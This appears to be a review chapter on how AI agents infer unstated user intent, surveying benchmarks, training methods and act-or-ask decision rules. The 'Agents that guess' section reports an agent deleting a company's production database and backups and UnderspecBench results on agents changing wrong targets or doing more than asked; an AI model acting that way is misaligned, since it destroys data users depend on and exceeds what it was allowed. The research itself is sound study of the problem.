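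Another approach is to observe experts in different environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes results showing that, under certain conditions, these observations can determine the reward up to a constant. This helps with the ordinary ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, but it assumes that the experts act nearly optimally. Without that assumption, the observations can't rule out the reversed explanation, in which the expert minimises the opposite reward, because it predicts the same behaviour in every environment.

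A machine can also learn from corrections, ratings and written rewards, but it needs a model of how people produce each. In inverse reward design, for example, reversing the signs of both the true reward and β leaves exp(β × V) and Z unchanged, so the calculation can't distinguish a competent designer from one who reliably writes the opposite of what they want. Combining sources helps if people make different errors in each. For example, someone who walks to the kitchen out of habit may still write "collect printout" on a to-do list.

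How a person reaches a decision could provide evidence about their goals that their behaviour doesn't. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but Bob is playing as if his is even stronger. Alice stays in. She may want to win the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want Bob to win and think his confidence means he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, its code could show whether it stays in when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. But the reader would have to know that a variable called "chance of winning" really represents that chance, and nobody has a guide to what the equivalent parts of the human brain represent.

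Asking is often the most practical way to separate a goal from a mistake. The employees with the old floor plan would say yes if asked whether they wanted to go to the kitchen, but if asked what they wanted to do there, they would say "print something", which would reveal the mistake. This assumes that people understand the question, know the answer and usually give it truthfully. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), which extends assistance games to assistants that converse with users, also assumes a model of how users respond, but it tests the assistant with simulated users whose behaviour differs from that model.

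## Inferring intent from instructions in ordinary language

Most people tell a language model what they want in a few sentences. Sentences can convey things that examples and behaviour can't, such as a reason or an exception, but they still leave a lot to the reader. Suppose a club secretary writes, "Clean up the members list and send it to the printer." The request sounds complete, but it leaves at least five kinds of question open:

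| What is missing | Question |
|---|---|
| Reference | Which file is "the members list", and is "the printer" a machine or a firm? |
| Scope | Does cleaning up mean removing duplicates, or also deleting people who have left? |
| Standards | How accurate must the list be, and in what order? |
| Purpose | Is the list for name badges or for a directory? |
| Requirements the user doesn't know about | Have any members asked the club not to publish their addresses? |

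Learning one thing about what a user wants often settles other questions. If the user wants a list of people for name badges, for example, the list doesn't need addresses, so nobody has to check who wanted theirs kept private.

Missing references are usually the easiest omissions to notice. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) studies questions people ask about images. To make such a question clear on its own, a model has to add the subject, the situation and any names, and replace words such as "this" and "here".

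Missing standards are harder to spot because they seem obvious to everyone involved. Yao and colleagues compare them to "must-be" features, which customers take for granted and never mention. In their audit of coding benchmarks, they treat an unstated requirement as part of the task if most models' attempts meet it. They acknowledge that this rule can miss some clear requirements. An agent may recognise a requirement and still skip it, because rewards based on tests don't count untested behaviour, and the software that runs agents often includes instructions to change as little as possible.

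Unstated requirements are common in real work. For each of 163 real changes to software projects, *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) lists an average of 4.5 unstated requirements that matter to the code. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests 16 models on 205 scenarios in which a simple request comes with an unstated constraint, such as protecting someone's privacy or avoiding serious damage. An agent could discover each constraint by exploring a simulated environment, but the best model passed only 48.3% of the scenarios.

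### Where to find the answer

The secretary knows which printer to use and can say so if asked. Even people who know every detail tend to leave some out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes an earlier study in which annotators passed on instructions through a chat window. They had the complete instructions in front of them but conveyed everything only 34% of the time.

If the privacy requests are in a file that a predecessor kept, the secretary may not know who made them. When asked, the secretary would then say "I don't know" or, worse, give a confident wrong answer, so the agent has to look in the file. The agent can learn other things only by trying them. For example, it may have to send the printing firm a sample to learn whether the firm accepts the format.

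Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, ask what someone must write down if an agent can read the rest in the project. For each of 72 coding sessions from a company, they had a model write a specification from the conversation and the finished code. A second agent, without access to the conversation or that code, then tried to rebuild the code from the specification. Each specification has a section for "undiscoverable facts", which an agent can't infer from the existing code.

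In one session, a developer rewrote a tool that deletes leftover records. The facts that an agent could not discover for itself included the meaning of four status codes. The second agent scored 6 out of 6 with the full specification but 0.5 with the developer's own summary of the change, partly because it confused failed reads with failed deletions. Across all the sessions, the specifications averaged 5.06, or 5.74 after revision. This is good evidence that a fairly short text can be enough for an agent that can read the project. But the model could see the finished code when it wrote each text, and a user at the start of a project has no finished code to look at.

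### How language models learn to fill gaps

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. The text isn't labeled with what its writers wanted, but their goals affect what they write, so a model that infers those goals predicts better. For example, a text that begins "I'm writing to complain about" is more likely to go on to demand a refund than to give a recipe. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models therefore infer some of the goals and beliefs of a text's likely writer, and that these inferences shape what the models write next.

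*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) found evidence that six models infer a person's intent. Someone who mentions an achievement may want the reader to acknowledge it or to assess it. Kwon trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict which the person wanted. It worked for all six models, even in versions trained only to predict text. But three of the six didn't act on the distinction by default, so a model can infer an intention without using it.

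A model that only predicts text also has no particular reason to obey. Given "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", it might produce four more requests of the same kind, as if continuing a page of writing prompts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into InstructGPT:

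1. Contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The first model answered another 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

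InstructGPT was trained to follow users' explicit intentions as well as implicit ones, such as wanting a true answer. Contractors who compared answers preferred InstructGPT's to those of an equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They also preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters to GPT-3's own.

Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to judge what somebody else had wanted. InstructGPT therefore learned how a careful stranger would interpret a request. Contractors who had supplied no training data liked its answers about as much as those who had, so the model wasn't just matching the tastes of the people who trained it. But this is weak evidence of how well it handles requests that people interpret differently. InstructGPT also sometimes treated a false premise in an instruction as true.

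Developers have since added training on tasks that a program can score, such as writing code that passes tests, and have given models tools for reading files and running code. Of the two changes, the tools matter more for inferring intent, because an agent can use them to look for evidence of what the user meant by a particular request. Some developers have published rules on when a model should follow the spirit of a request rather than its letter.

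### Typical readings and particular users

Suppose 70% of people who write "remove duplicates" want to keep one copy of each number, and 30% want to remove every copy of any repeated number. A model that always chooses the first reading is right 70% of the time. One that picks a reading at random in the same proportions is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Training on people's preferences therefore favours always choosing the first reading. This is the best guess without other information, but the other 30% of users get the wrong result every time they try.

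Evidence about the particular user can change the best guess. Suppose the program already contains a function that handles one-time visitors, and such a function is six times as likely to be there if the user wants the second reading as if they want the first. The odds for the second reading rise from 30:70 to 180:70, a probability of 72%. The pragmatic listener described earlier does a similar calculation with the examples a user chose not to give.

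Lahiri writes that a human developer resolves an ambiguous request through conversation and knowledge of the field, while a model matches patterns in its training data "with no grounding in the user's specific intent". This describes a model that has only the request, but it is too strong for an agent that also reads the user's files.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how well typical readings of a prompt supply the requirements it leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and they checked the answers against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but 22.9% for requirements that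 apply only in some situations, such as warning travellers about the weather.

Correct guesses about unstated requirements were also unstable across model updates. Large drops in how often a model met a requirement were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Stating every requirement wasn't a good remedy, because performance fell by up to 19% as the list grew. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably follow long lists better.

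Real users often correct such guesses. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. Users corrected the agent, reported a failure, rejected its work or interrupted it in half of all turns, while agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. A model rated 87.5% of the sessions at 50 or more out of 100 for success, so most users seem to have got roughly what they wanted. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, and other people may use agents differently.

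### Turning a guess into a check

A user who can't read code may not notice that a model has guessed wrong. A postcondition or a test shows the guess in a form that somebody can check. Endres and colleagues had models write postconditions from the comments in real Java programs. One comment described `width` as the number of characters to display per line. The function indented every line after the first and made some of them too long. GPT-4 wrote this condition, in which `rVal` is the function's result:

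```java
assert rVal.toString().lines().allMatch(line -> line.length() <= width);
```

The condition fails on the faulty version and holds on the repaired one, so the researchers count the bug as caught. The one-in-eight result mentioned earlier is 64 of 525 bugs, pooled across two models and two kinds of prompt. The best single combination of model and prompt caught 47, or 9%.

*SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, 2025) extended the method to conditions that compare a program's state before and after a function runs. For example, a function that reads a quoted string should move its reading position forward. A condition in the earlier format checked the position only after the call, so it couldn't detect whether the position had moved. SpecProbe's format lets the model save the position before the call.

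| Model | Format | Bugs tested | Bugs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Earlier | 525 | 47 (9.0%) |
| GPT-4o | Earlier | 726 | 57 (7.9%) |
| GPT-4o | SpecProbe | 726 | 88 (12.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | SpecProbe | 726 | 233 (32.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | SpecProbe | 29 recent bugs | 4 (13.8%) |

The new format helped, and a better model helped more. But the older bugs and their repairs have been public for years, so GPT-5.5 may have seen them in training. The 29 bugs in the last row avoid most of this problem, but they are too few for a precise estimate.

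Checks also raise false alarms. Zhang and colleagues used a small model of their own to write one condition for each of 500 methods that hadn't needed repair, and 94 of the conditions failed. The researchers judged that 84 of these were wrong or too strict, seven resulted from unclear documentation, and three exposed a real conflict between documentation and code. A stronger model would probably do better, but a failed check may well mean that the model inferred the wrong intent.

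The same small model caught none of 39 bugs in code that reads or writes streams of data, mostly because nobody had documented the rules that the code broke. In one case, empty input should have produced empty output, but the function added a line break.

Other tools ask the user to choose between readings. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, which translates English statements about Java code into checkable conditions. Because the user may have written a statement to find a bug, Monty keeps both the likeliest translation that the code satisfies and the likeliest one that it violates, then shows the user a case where the two differ. With a fairly small language model, asking the user raised the share of Monty's answers that were correct from 75% to 91.6% on one set of statements. A program that knew the right translation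 played the user, so the gain may be smaller with real users.

TiCoder does something similar with tests. If a user asks for code that finds the elements two lists share, TiCoder may propose a test in which [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] should give [2,2]. Rejecting this test rules out every candidate program that keeps repeats. In a study of 15 professional developers that Lahiri describes, participants judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% of the time without it.

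### Instructions as evidence

Suppose an online shop's checkout keeps timing out, and the owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again". The shop's logs show that when a payment times out, the customer has usually paid already and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that only adds the retry will charge those customers twice. The owner didn't know this could happen, but would have objected if anyone had mentioned it.

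*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses this case to distinguish the stated requirements, the true requirements and the requirements the agent infers. The paper uses "outcome aligned" to describe an agent that meets the true requirements when the user has stated only some of them.

They first studied 100 sessions from SWE-chat. In 56% of them, the first instruction omitted something that later proved necessary. Annotators judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. The paper's introduction describes the source of these inferences as "the project", but the annotators treated everything earlier in the session as available evidence, including errors from the agent's own attempts. The agent could therefore probably have inferred a smaller share before starting work.

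Liu and colleagues then built a benchmark, TiGanEval, with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as machine-learning experiments. Each task has five true requirements that a program can check, and an agent can discover all of them by reading files and records or running experiments. AI agents produced the tasks by removing information from complete task descriptions, and human experts reviewed the tasks. An agent's score on a task is the share of the five requirements its work meets, and it succeeds if its work meets all five.

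The agents worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** The instruction states every requirement.
- **Partial:** The instruction states only what the owner knows, and the prompt tells the agent to treat the owner's messages as evidence.
- **Literal:** The instruction is the same as in the partial condition, but the prompt tells the agent to do only what it says.

A test condition that gives an agent all the information shows whether it can do the work. Without this condition, it is hard to tell whether an agent failed because it missed a requirement or because it codes poorly. In *ICAE-Bench* (2026), where agents build software from vague requests, GPT-5.5 recovered more of the requirements than Claude Opus 4.8 but scored a point lower overall.

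With an incomplete instruction, agents could submit up to four times. After each failure, a model playing the owner described one consequence, such as a double charge, without giving the rule behind it. The table shows the success rates of the eight strongest models:

| Model | Literal, first try | Partial, first try | Partial, fourth try | Full, first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
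| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% | 4.7% | 28.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 3.1% | 23.4% | 60.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 18.8% | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 6.3% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 82.8% |

On the first try, success was 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with the full one. Three more tries with feedback didn't close the gap for any model.

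The loss is so large partly because an agent succeeds only if it meets all five requirements. MiMo-v2.6-Pro's score fell by only 25 points, from 94.1% to 69.4%. If it met each requirement independently with those probabilities, its success rate would fall by 58 points, from 0.941⁵ ≈ 74% to 0.694⁵ ≈ 16%. Requiring all five makes sense for a payment system, where one double charge is serious, but the score is a better measure of how much the agents inferred.

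### Prompts, plans and causes of failure

Agents scored 16 to 34 points higher on their first try when told to treat the instruction as evidence than when given a literal prompt, which forbade them to infer further requirements from documentation or failed experiments. Few users would impose that rule, so an ordinary agent would probably gain less from being told to treat the instruction as evidence.

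Requiring three models to investigate and write a plan before changing any code didn't help much. Kimi-K3's score fell from 68.8% to 55.3% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's from 66.3% to 55.0%, while GPT-5.6-Luna's rose from 41.6% to 45.9%. The success rate didn't rise for any of the three. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

Models also inferred less in the research tasks. With partial instructions, they reached 56% to 81% of their full-instruction score on software tasks but only 30% to 66% on research tasks. A software fault tends to show up when the agent runs the program, but a badly designed experiment may run without errors, so the agent has to read the records to learn what the design requires.

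Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts with partial instructions, from all twelve models they tested:

| Main cause | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent replaced a documented rule with one of its own | 25 |
| A test run showed the fault, but the agent didn't fix it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the owner's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
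| The agent never ran the experiment that would have settled the matter | 5 |
| A repair broke something that had worked | 4 |
| The agent repeated itself, ran out of budget or otherwise broke down | 24 |

More than half of the breakdowns came from four small models. In the first two rows, the agents had the evidence or could easily have found it, so giving them more to read wouldn't have been enough.

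One task shows the difference between fixing the case a user complains about and fixing the rule behind it. Marek, the owner of a group of online services, wants a nightly check that their settings still match an approved list. GPT-5.6-Luna's first version met one of the five requirements. When Marek complained that the same problem appeared more than once, Luna adopted the project's own method of identifying records, which removed the repeats and also met a requirement Marek hadn't mentioned. After two more complaints, Luna met all five. GPT-5.6-Sol removed the repeats Marek had described, but others appeared. It then resubmitted the same work twice and never met more than two requirements.

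### Designed requirements and a simulated owner

TiGanEval's partial instructions are much less complete than many real ones. They state none of the five requirements in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%. In the SWE-chat sample, 44% of first instructions omitted nothing important. During TiGanEval's design, an AI agent also checked that success differed between full and partial instructions, and investigated tasks where it didn't. The benchmark was therefore built to expose a gap, and its loss of 53 to 67 points isn't an estimate of the loss in ordinary work.

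The designers also decided what the true requirements were. Reviewers checked that the evidence in each project supported only one required behaviour, which makes scoring fair. The evidence in real projects is less clear. In Marek's task, the recorded runs show that a problem that disappears and later returns must get a new entry. In a real project, the same pattern might be an old bug, or the owner might prefer to reopen the earlier entry. An agent that treats every pattern in the records as a requirement would preserve mistakes as well as intended behaviour.

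The simulated owner was consistent. When the researchers regenerated 30 of its messages five times each, 96% of the new versions conveyed exactly what the owner had observed. Repeating the whole evaluation for two models changed average scores by only a few points. But real owners volunteer information, reveal requirements gradually and change their minds, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out much of this behavior.

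Even so, the comparison between conditions is convincing in itself. The same agents, with the same tools, did the work far more often when given written requirements, although they could have discovered all of them on their own.

### A procedure for an agent

The failures suggest a way to handle an incomplete instruction:

1. Read the instruction and separate what the user wants from what the user believes. The shop owner wants customers to be able to pay. That a timed-out payment has failed is a belief, and a retry is a proposed solution that depends on it.
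2. Search the project for evidence. This includes its documentation, records of past runs and nearby code, as well as experiments that are safe to run.
3. List the requirements with the source of each. Write them as general rules, because a report of one double charge is evidence for the rule that nobody should pay twice.
4. Mark what is still uncertain, and note whether the user, the project or a test could settle it.

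The list for Marek's nightly check might look like this. The first five rows simplify the benchmark's requirements, and the last is an invented example of something still uncertain.

| Requirement | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The order in which settings appear doesn't matter | Marek's message | Stated |
| A continuing problem keeps a single entry | Entries and dates in recorded runs | Inferred |
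| A problem that disappears and returns gets a new entry | Recorded nightly scans | Inferred, unless this is an old bug |
| The compliance figure covers every service on the approved list | The project's README file | Inferred |
| Deleting an approved list deletes only the entries that belong to it | A recorded test run | Inferred |
| Somebody gets a warning if the check itself doesn't run | None | Uncertain; Marek could decide |

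The sources let Marek challenge an inference without reading the code, and they help the agent notice when it is about to replace a documented rule with its own. Before submitting, the agent should test its work against every row and fix any problems it finds. Nobody has tested this exact procedure, and the results for planning suggest that an agent may stop looking once it has written a list, so it should keep adding to the list as it works.

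## Choosing whether to act or ask

An agent that has searched the project and still isn't sure what the user wants can act on its best guess, ask a question, or do nothing. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposes estimating the probability that the guess is right, using it to calculate the expected value of each option, and choosing the option with the highest value.

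Suppose the club secretary tells an agent to clean up "the members list", and the agent finds two files that could be the list. Cleaning up the right file is worth 10. Asking which file to use is worth 7, because the agent then cleans up the right file but the interruption costs the secretary 3. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent overwrites the wrong file, the damage is 40. If p is the probability that the agent's guess is right, the expected value of acting is

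10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

The expected value of acting is more than 7 only when p is above 0.94. If the agent saves a copy of the file first, the loss from a wrong guess might be only 5. The expected value is then 15p − 5, so the threshold falls to 0.80.

| Probability that the guess is right | Act, if a mistake costs 40 | Act, if a mistake costs 5 | Ask | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −15 | 2.5 | 7 | 0 |
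| 0.80 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.94 | 7 | 9.1 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 7 | 0 |

In this example, asking always beats doing nothing, because the secretary certainly wants one of the files cleaned up. Horvitz's own program, LookOut, was designed for users who might not want help. It read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar or offer to open it. It could also do nothing, because even an offer would annoy a user who didn't want to schedule a meeting.

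With the same numbers, an unwanted offer is worth −3, so the expected value of asking is 10p − 3. The program should do nothing when p is below 0.3. If a mistake is worth −40, it should ask when p is between 0.3 and 0.925, and act above that. If a mistake is worth −5, it should ask only between 0.3 and 0.4, and act above 0.4.

The values change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else and less bad when the screen has free space, while doing nothing is worse when the user is in a hurry. LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves.

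### Overconfident guesses

The rule works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that guesses given a probability of 0.95 are right about 95% of the time. If they are right only 80% of the time, the agent still acts, because 0.95 is above the threshold of 0.94. When a mistake is worth −40, these actions are worth 0 on average, while asking would have been worth 7.

Even if 0.95 had been accurate, acting would have been worth 7.5, only 0.5 more than asking. Near the threshold, an agent therefore gains very little from acting when it is right about its own reliability and can lose a lot when it is wrong. The same overconfidence does no harm if a mistake loses 5, because acting with a true probability of 0.80 is then worth as much as asking. When a mistake loses 40, an underconfident agent that always asks, even though it would be right 99% of the time, gives up 2.5 each time.

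Developers can check calibration by grouping past guesses by their stated probability and counting how many in each group were right. This is easier for LookOut, which made the same kind of guess about every email, than for an agent that gets a new kind of request each day.

### Choosing a question

A good question divides the remaining readings. Suppose the secretary's request leaves three things open: whether to remove people who have left, whether to include addresses, and whether to sort by name or by date of joining. This gives eight readings. Asking about each choice in turn rules out half of the remaining readings, so three questions are enough. An agent that described one complete reading at a time and asked "Is this what you want?" would need between one and seven questions, and 4.4 on average if all eight readings were equally likely.

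If some readings are more likely than others, the agent should ask the question that splits the total probability, rather than the number of readings, as evenly as possible. When one reading has a probability of 70% and the other seven share the remaining 30%, the agent should ask about the likely one first. It then needs fewer than two questions on average.

But a question can distinguish between interpretations of a request without helping the agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers may reveal a lot about the user, but it won't help the agent choose between the two flights. Asking when the user has to arrive may be enough to decide which one to book.

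Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, therefore compare what the agent can expect to achieve before and after each possible answer:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The agent asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the interruption, then repeats the calculation. If no question is worth asking, it acts.

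For example, suppose the agent is 70% sure which file is the members list, and a mistake has a value of −5. Acting now is worth 5.5, and acting after an answer is worth 10, so the question is worth 4.5. The interruption has a value of −3, so the agent should ask. If, before asking, it notices that the secretary edited one of the files yesterday, and this raises the probability to 90%, acting now is worth 8.5. The question is then worth 1.5, which doesn't make up for the interruption, so the agent should act without asking.

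Many earlier systems ask whenever their confidence is below a fixed level. Dong and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this rule with a guessing game in which naming the right animal is worth 1 point and diagnosing the right disease is worth 10. At the same level of confidence, an extra question may be worthwhile for the disease but not for the animal. Across four kinds of task, their method did at least as well as the best fixed level in 18 of 20 comparisons, although the researchers had tuned the fixed level for each. The method gets its probabilities by prompting the language model, so they can still be overconfident, and somebody has to decide how heavily to weigh mistakes and interruptions.

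### Tests as questions

TiCoder, the tool that shows users proposed tests, asks about a program's behaviour instead of the wording of a request. A language model writes both the candidate programs and the tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program, so it needs no constraint solver to find inputs that distinguish the programs. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) score each test by counting the programs that pass it and the programs that fail it, then dividing the smaller count by the larger.

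Suppose a model has written ten programs for "remove duplicates". Six keep the first copy of each number, one keeps the last copy, and three remove every copy of a repeated number.

| Proposed test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1,2,3] gives [1,2,3] | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,3,2,4] | 1 | 9 | 0.11 |
| [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

TiCoder would show the user the last test because either answer removes a large share of the programs. Six programs remain if the user accepts the test, and four remain if the user rejects it.

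The score ignores programs that crash, so TiCoder can waste a question. In one case, the highest-scoring test gave a function an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The task made no sense for an empty list, so the reference program crashed too. The simulated user could therefore only answer "undefined", which gave TiCoder no information.

In the study behind the 84% figure in the previous section, Fakhoury and colleagues gave 15 programmers three short Python tasks. For each task, the participants had to pick the correct program from five that an AI assistant had supposedly written, or say that none was correct. They used a different assistant for each task. One showed all five programs without asking anything. Another first asked whether two tests should pass or fail, and the third asked for the correct outputs for two inputs. These two assistants then removed the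 programs that didn't match the participant's answers.

| | No tests | Accept or reject tests | Supply the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Reported mental load, out of 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. The third assistant did worse partly because people make mistakes when they have to work out an answer. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the test "[1,2,4,6] gives 0" correctly accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. A wrong answer like this removes every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues think users must be able to skip a question.

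The study is encouraging but small, with 15 attempts for each assistant. It lists six participants from industry and nine from academia, though Lahiri calls them professional developers. The researchers chose tests that were sure to remove one or two of the wrong programs. Participants who answered correctly therefore had only three or four programs left to judge, and a random guess would have been right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%. Participants couldn't edit the code or the request. In ordinary work, the model may not write a useful test, or a test may be too complicated for the user to judge.

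Larger experiments with a simulated user suggest that questions mostly help to pick out a correct program that the model has already written. On a set of 427 short Python tasks, GPT-4's first program was right 67% of the time. Asking the user to accept or reject one test raised this to 82%, and asking about five raised it to 84%. In 100 attempts, the model wrote at least one correct program for 87% of the tasks. The simulated user never made a mistake, so real users would probably gain less.

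### Agents that guess

In 2026, a coding agent was working on a task for PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. The user meant the agent to work only in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, but the instruction didn't limit it to that copy. The agent reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, built UnderspecBench to measure how often agents overstep in this way. It has 69 kinds of task from the day-to-day running of software, such as deleting old branches, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. Each is based on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. For each task, the researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction, or 2,208 in all. The versions vary in three ways:

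- **Intent:** four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague one.
- **Target:** four levels, from the exact name of the thing to change to a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several things.
- **Possible damage:** two levels, one in which the action affects only a contained area and one in which it affects a shared or live system.

The files, tools and correct action stay the same in every version, so any change in an agent's behaviour comes from the wording. A program compares the system before and after each run. It counts the run as overstepping if the agent changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required.

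The agent overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted, or 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs. The paper's abstract gives the higher range without saying that it covers only runs in which the agent acted, but the introduction says so and the detailed results confirm it.

| Software and model | Acted | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs that acted | Asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
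| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

DeepSeek-v4 had the highest rate of completing the task correctly without overstepping, at 36.8% of runs, but it also overstepped most often. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have made its tendency to act look like a strength.

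Vague targets did the most harm. When the instruction named the exact target, agents that acted changed something they shouldn't have in 9.6% of runs. With the vaguest targets, they did so in 75.1%, and only 8.6% of their actions were entirely correct. That is far below the 80% probability the rule above would require for acting, even with a penalty of only 5 for a mistake. Vague intent did less damage, raising the share of wrong targets from 31.9% to 50.4%. An agent can often work out what to do with a file once it knows which file the user means. But if several files fit the description, the instruction doesn't identify the right one, and the agents tended to pick a plausible one nearby.

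The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction pointed to a contained area and 64.0% when it pointed to a shared or live system. Under Horvitz's rule, more harmful mistakes should raise the threshold for acting, so agents should act less often. Ji and colleagues suggest that an agent asks when it can see a specific gap to fill. If three branches could be "the old one", the obvious question is which one the user means. A warning that a mistake would be serious doesn't identify a missing fact for the agent to ask about. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, and the instructions covered only two levels of possible damage.

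How often a model asks also depends on the software it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex, which its developer makes for it, as in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues think this may be because Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user. If so, developers could get an existing model to ask more often without retraining it.

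These rates don't predict how often agents cause accidents. Three quarters of the instructions were vague to some degree about their target, the agents worked in simplified copies of real systems, and nobody had to approve their commands. Several of the models were also small, and stronger models might ask more often or guess better. But the comparison between exact and vague targets is convincing, and naming the exact thing they want changed is a simple precaution for users.

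### Learning when to ask

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that language models learn mainly to answer questions and get much less practice in noticing when they should ask one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents tended to invent a missing value instead of asking for it, and others in which ten models asked too little, especially later in a conversation. *InteractWeb-Bench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that build websites for simulated users, some of whom are vague and some of whom contradict themselves. The agents can ask the user, write code, inspect the page or submit it at any point, but even strong models often went ahead without clarifying the instructions.

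Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models told to ask when necessary either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method separately rewards deciding when to ask and asking useful questions. The first reward depends on whether the model asked when the request was ambiguous and answered when it wasn't. The second measures how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer, so vague questions receive little reward.

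*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measures how well coding agents ask clarifying questions. It makes three ambiguous versions of each of 750 programming tasks by removing the goal, removing technical conditions, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A simulated user answers from a script. GPT5-Coder asked about 66% of the missing conditions in its first reply and recovered 95% by the end of the conversation. It averaged 1.5 turns per recovered condition, while Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.4. The benchmark penalises slow questioning, but every task is ambiguous, so it can't show whether an agent would bother a user whose request was clear. AgentAbstain addresses this by pairing each case where the agent should hold back with a similar one where it should act.

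CLEAT trains an agent using measurements of how much asking a question changes its results. The agent continues a conversation from the same point, with the same hidden goal, several times after asking a particular question and several times without being made to ask it. The question's value is the difference between the average results. A separate small model learns to predict this value, and the agent learns from the same runs. Huang and colleagues remeasure these values during training because the agent needs fewer answers as it gets better at guessing and gains more from each answer as it gets better at using them.

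With a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten of the researchers' tests. On a travel-planning test it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative. The results also supported the point of the flight example. When the researchers guided training towards questions that revealed the most about the user, instead of those that most improved the result, scores on airline and telecoms tasks were lower than with no guidance.

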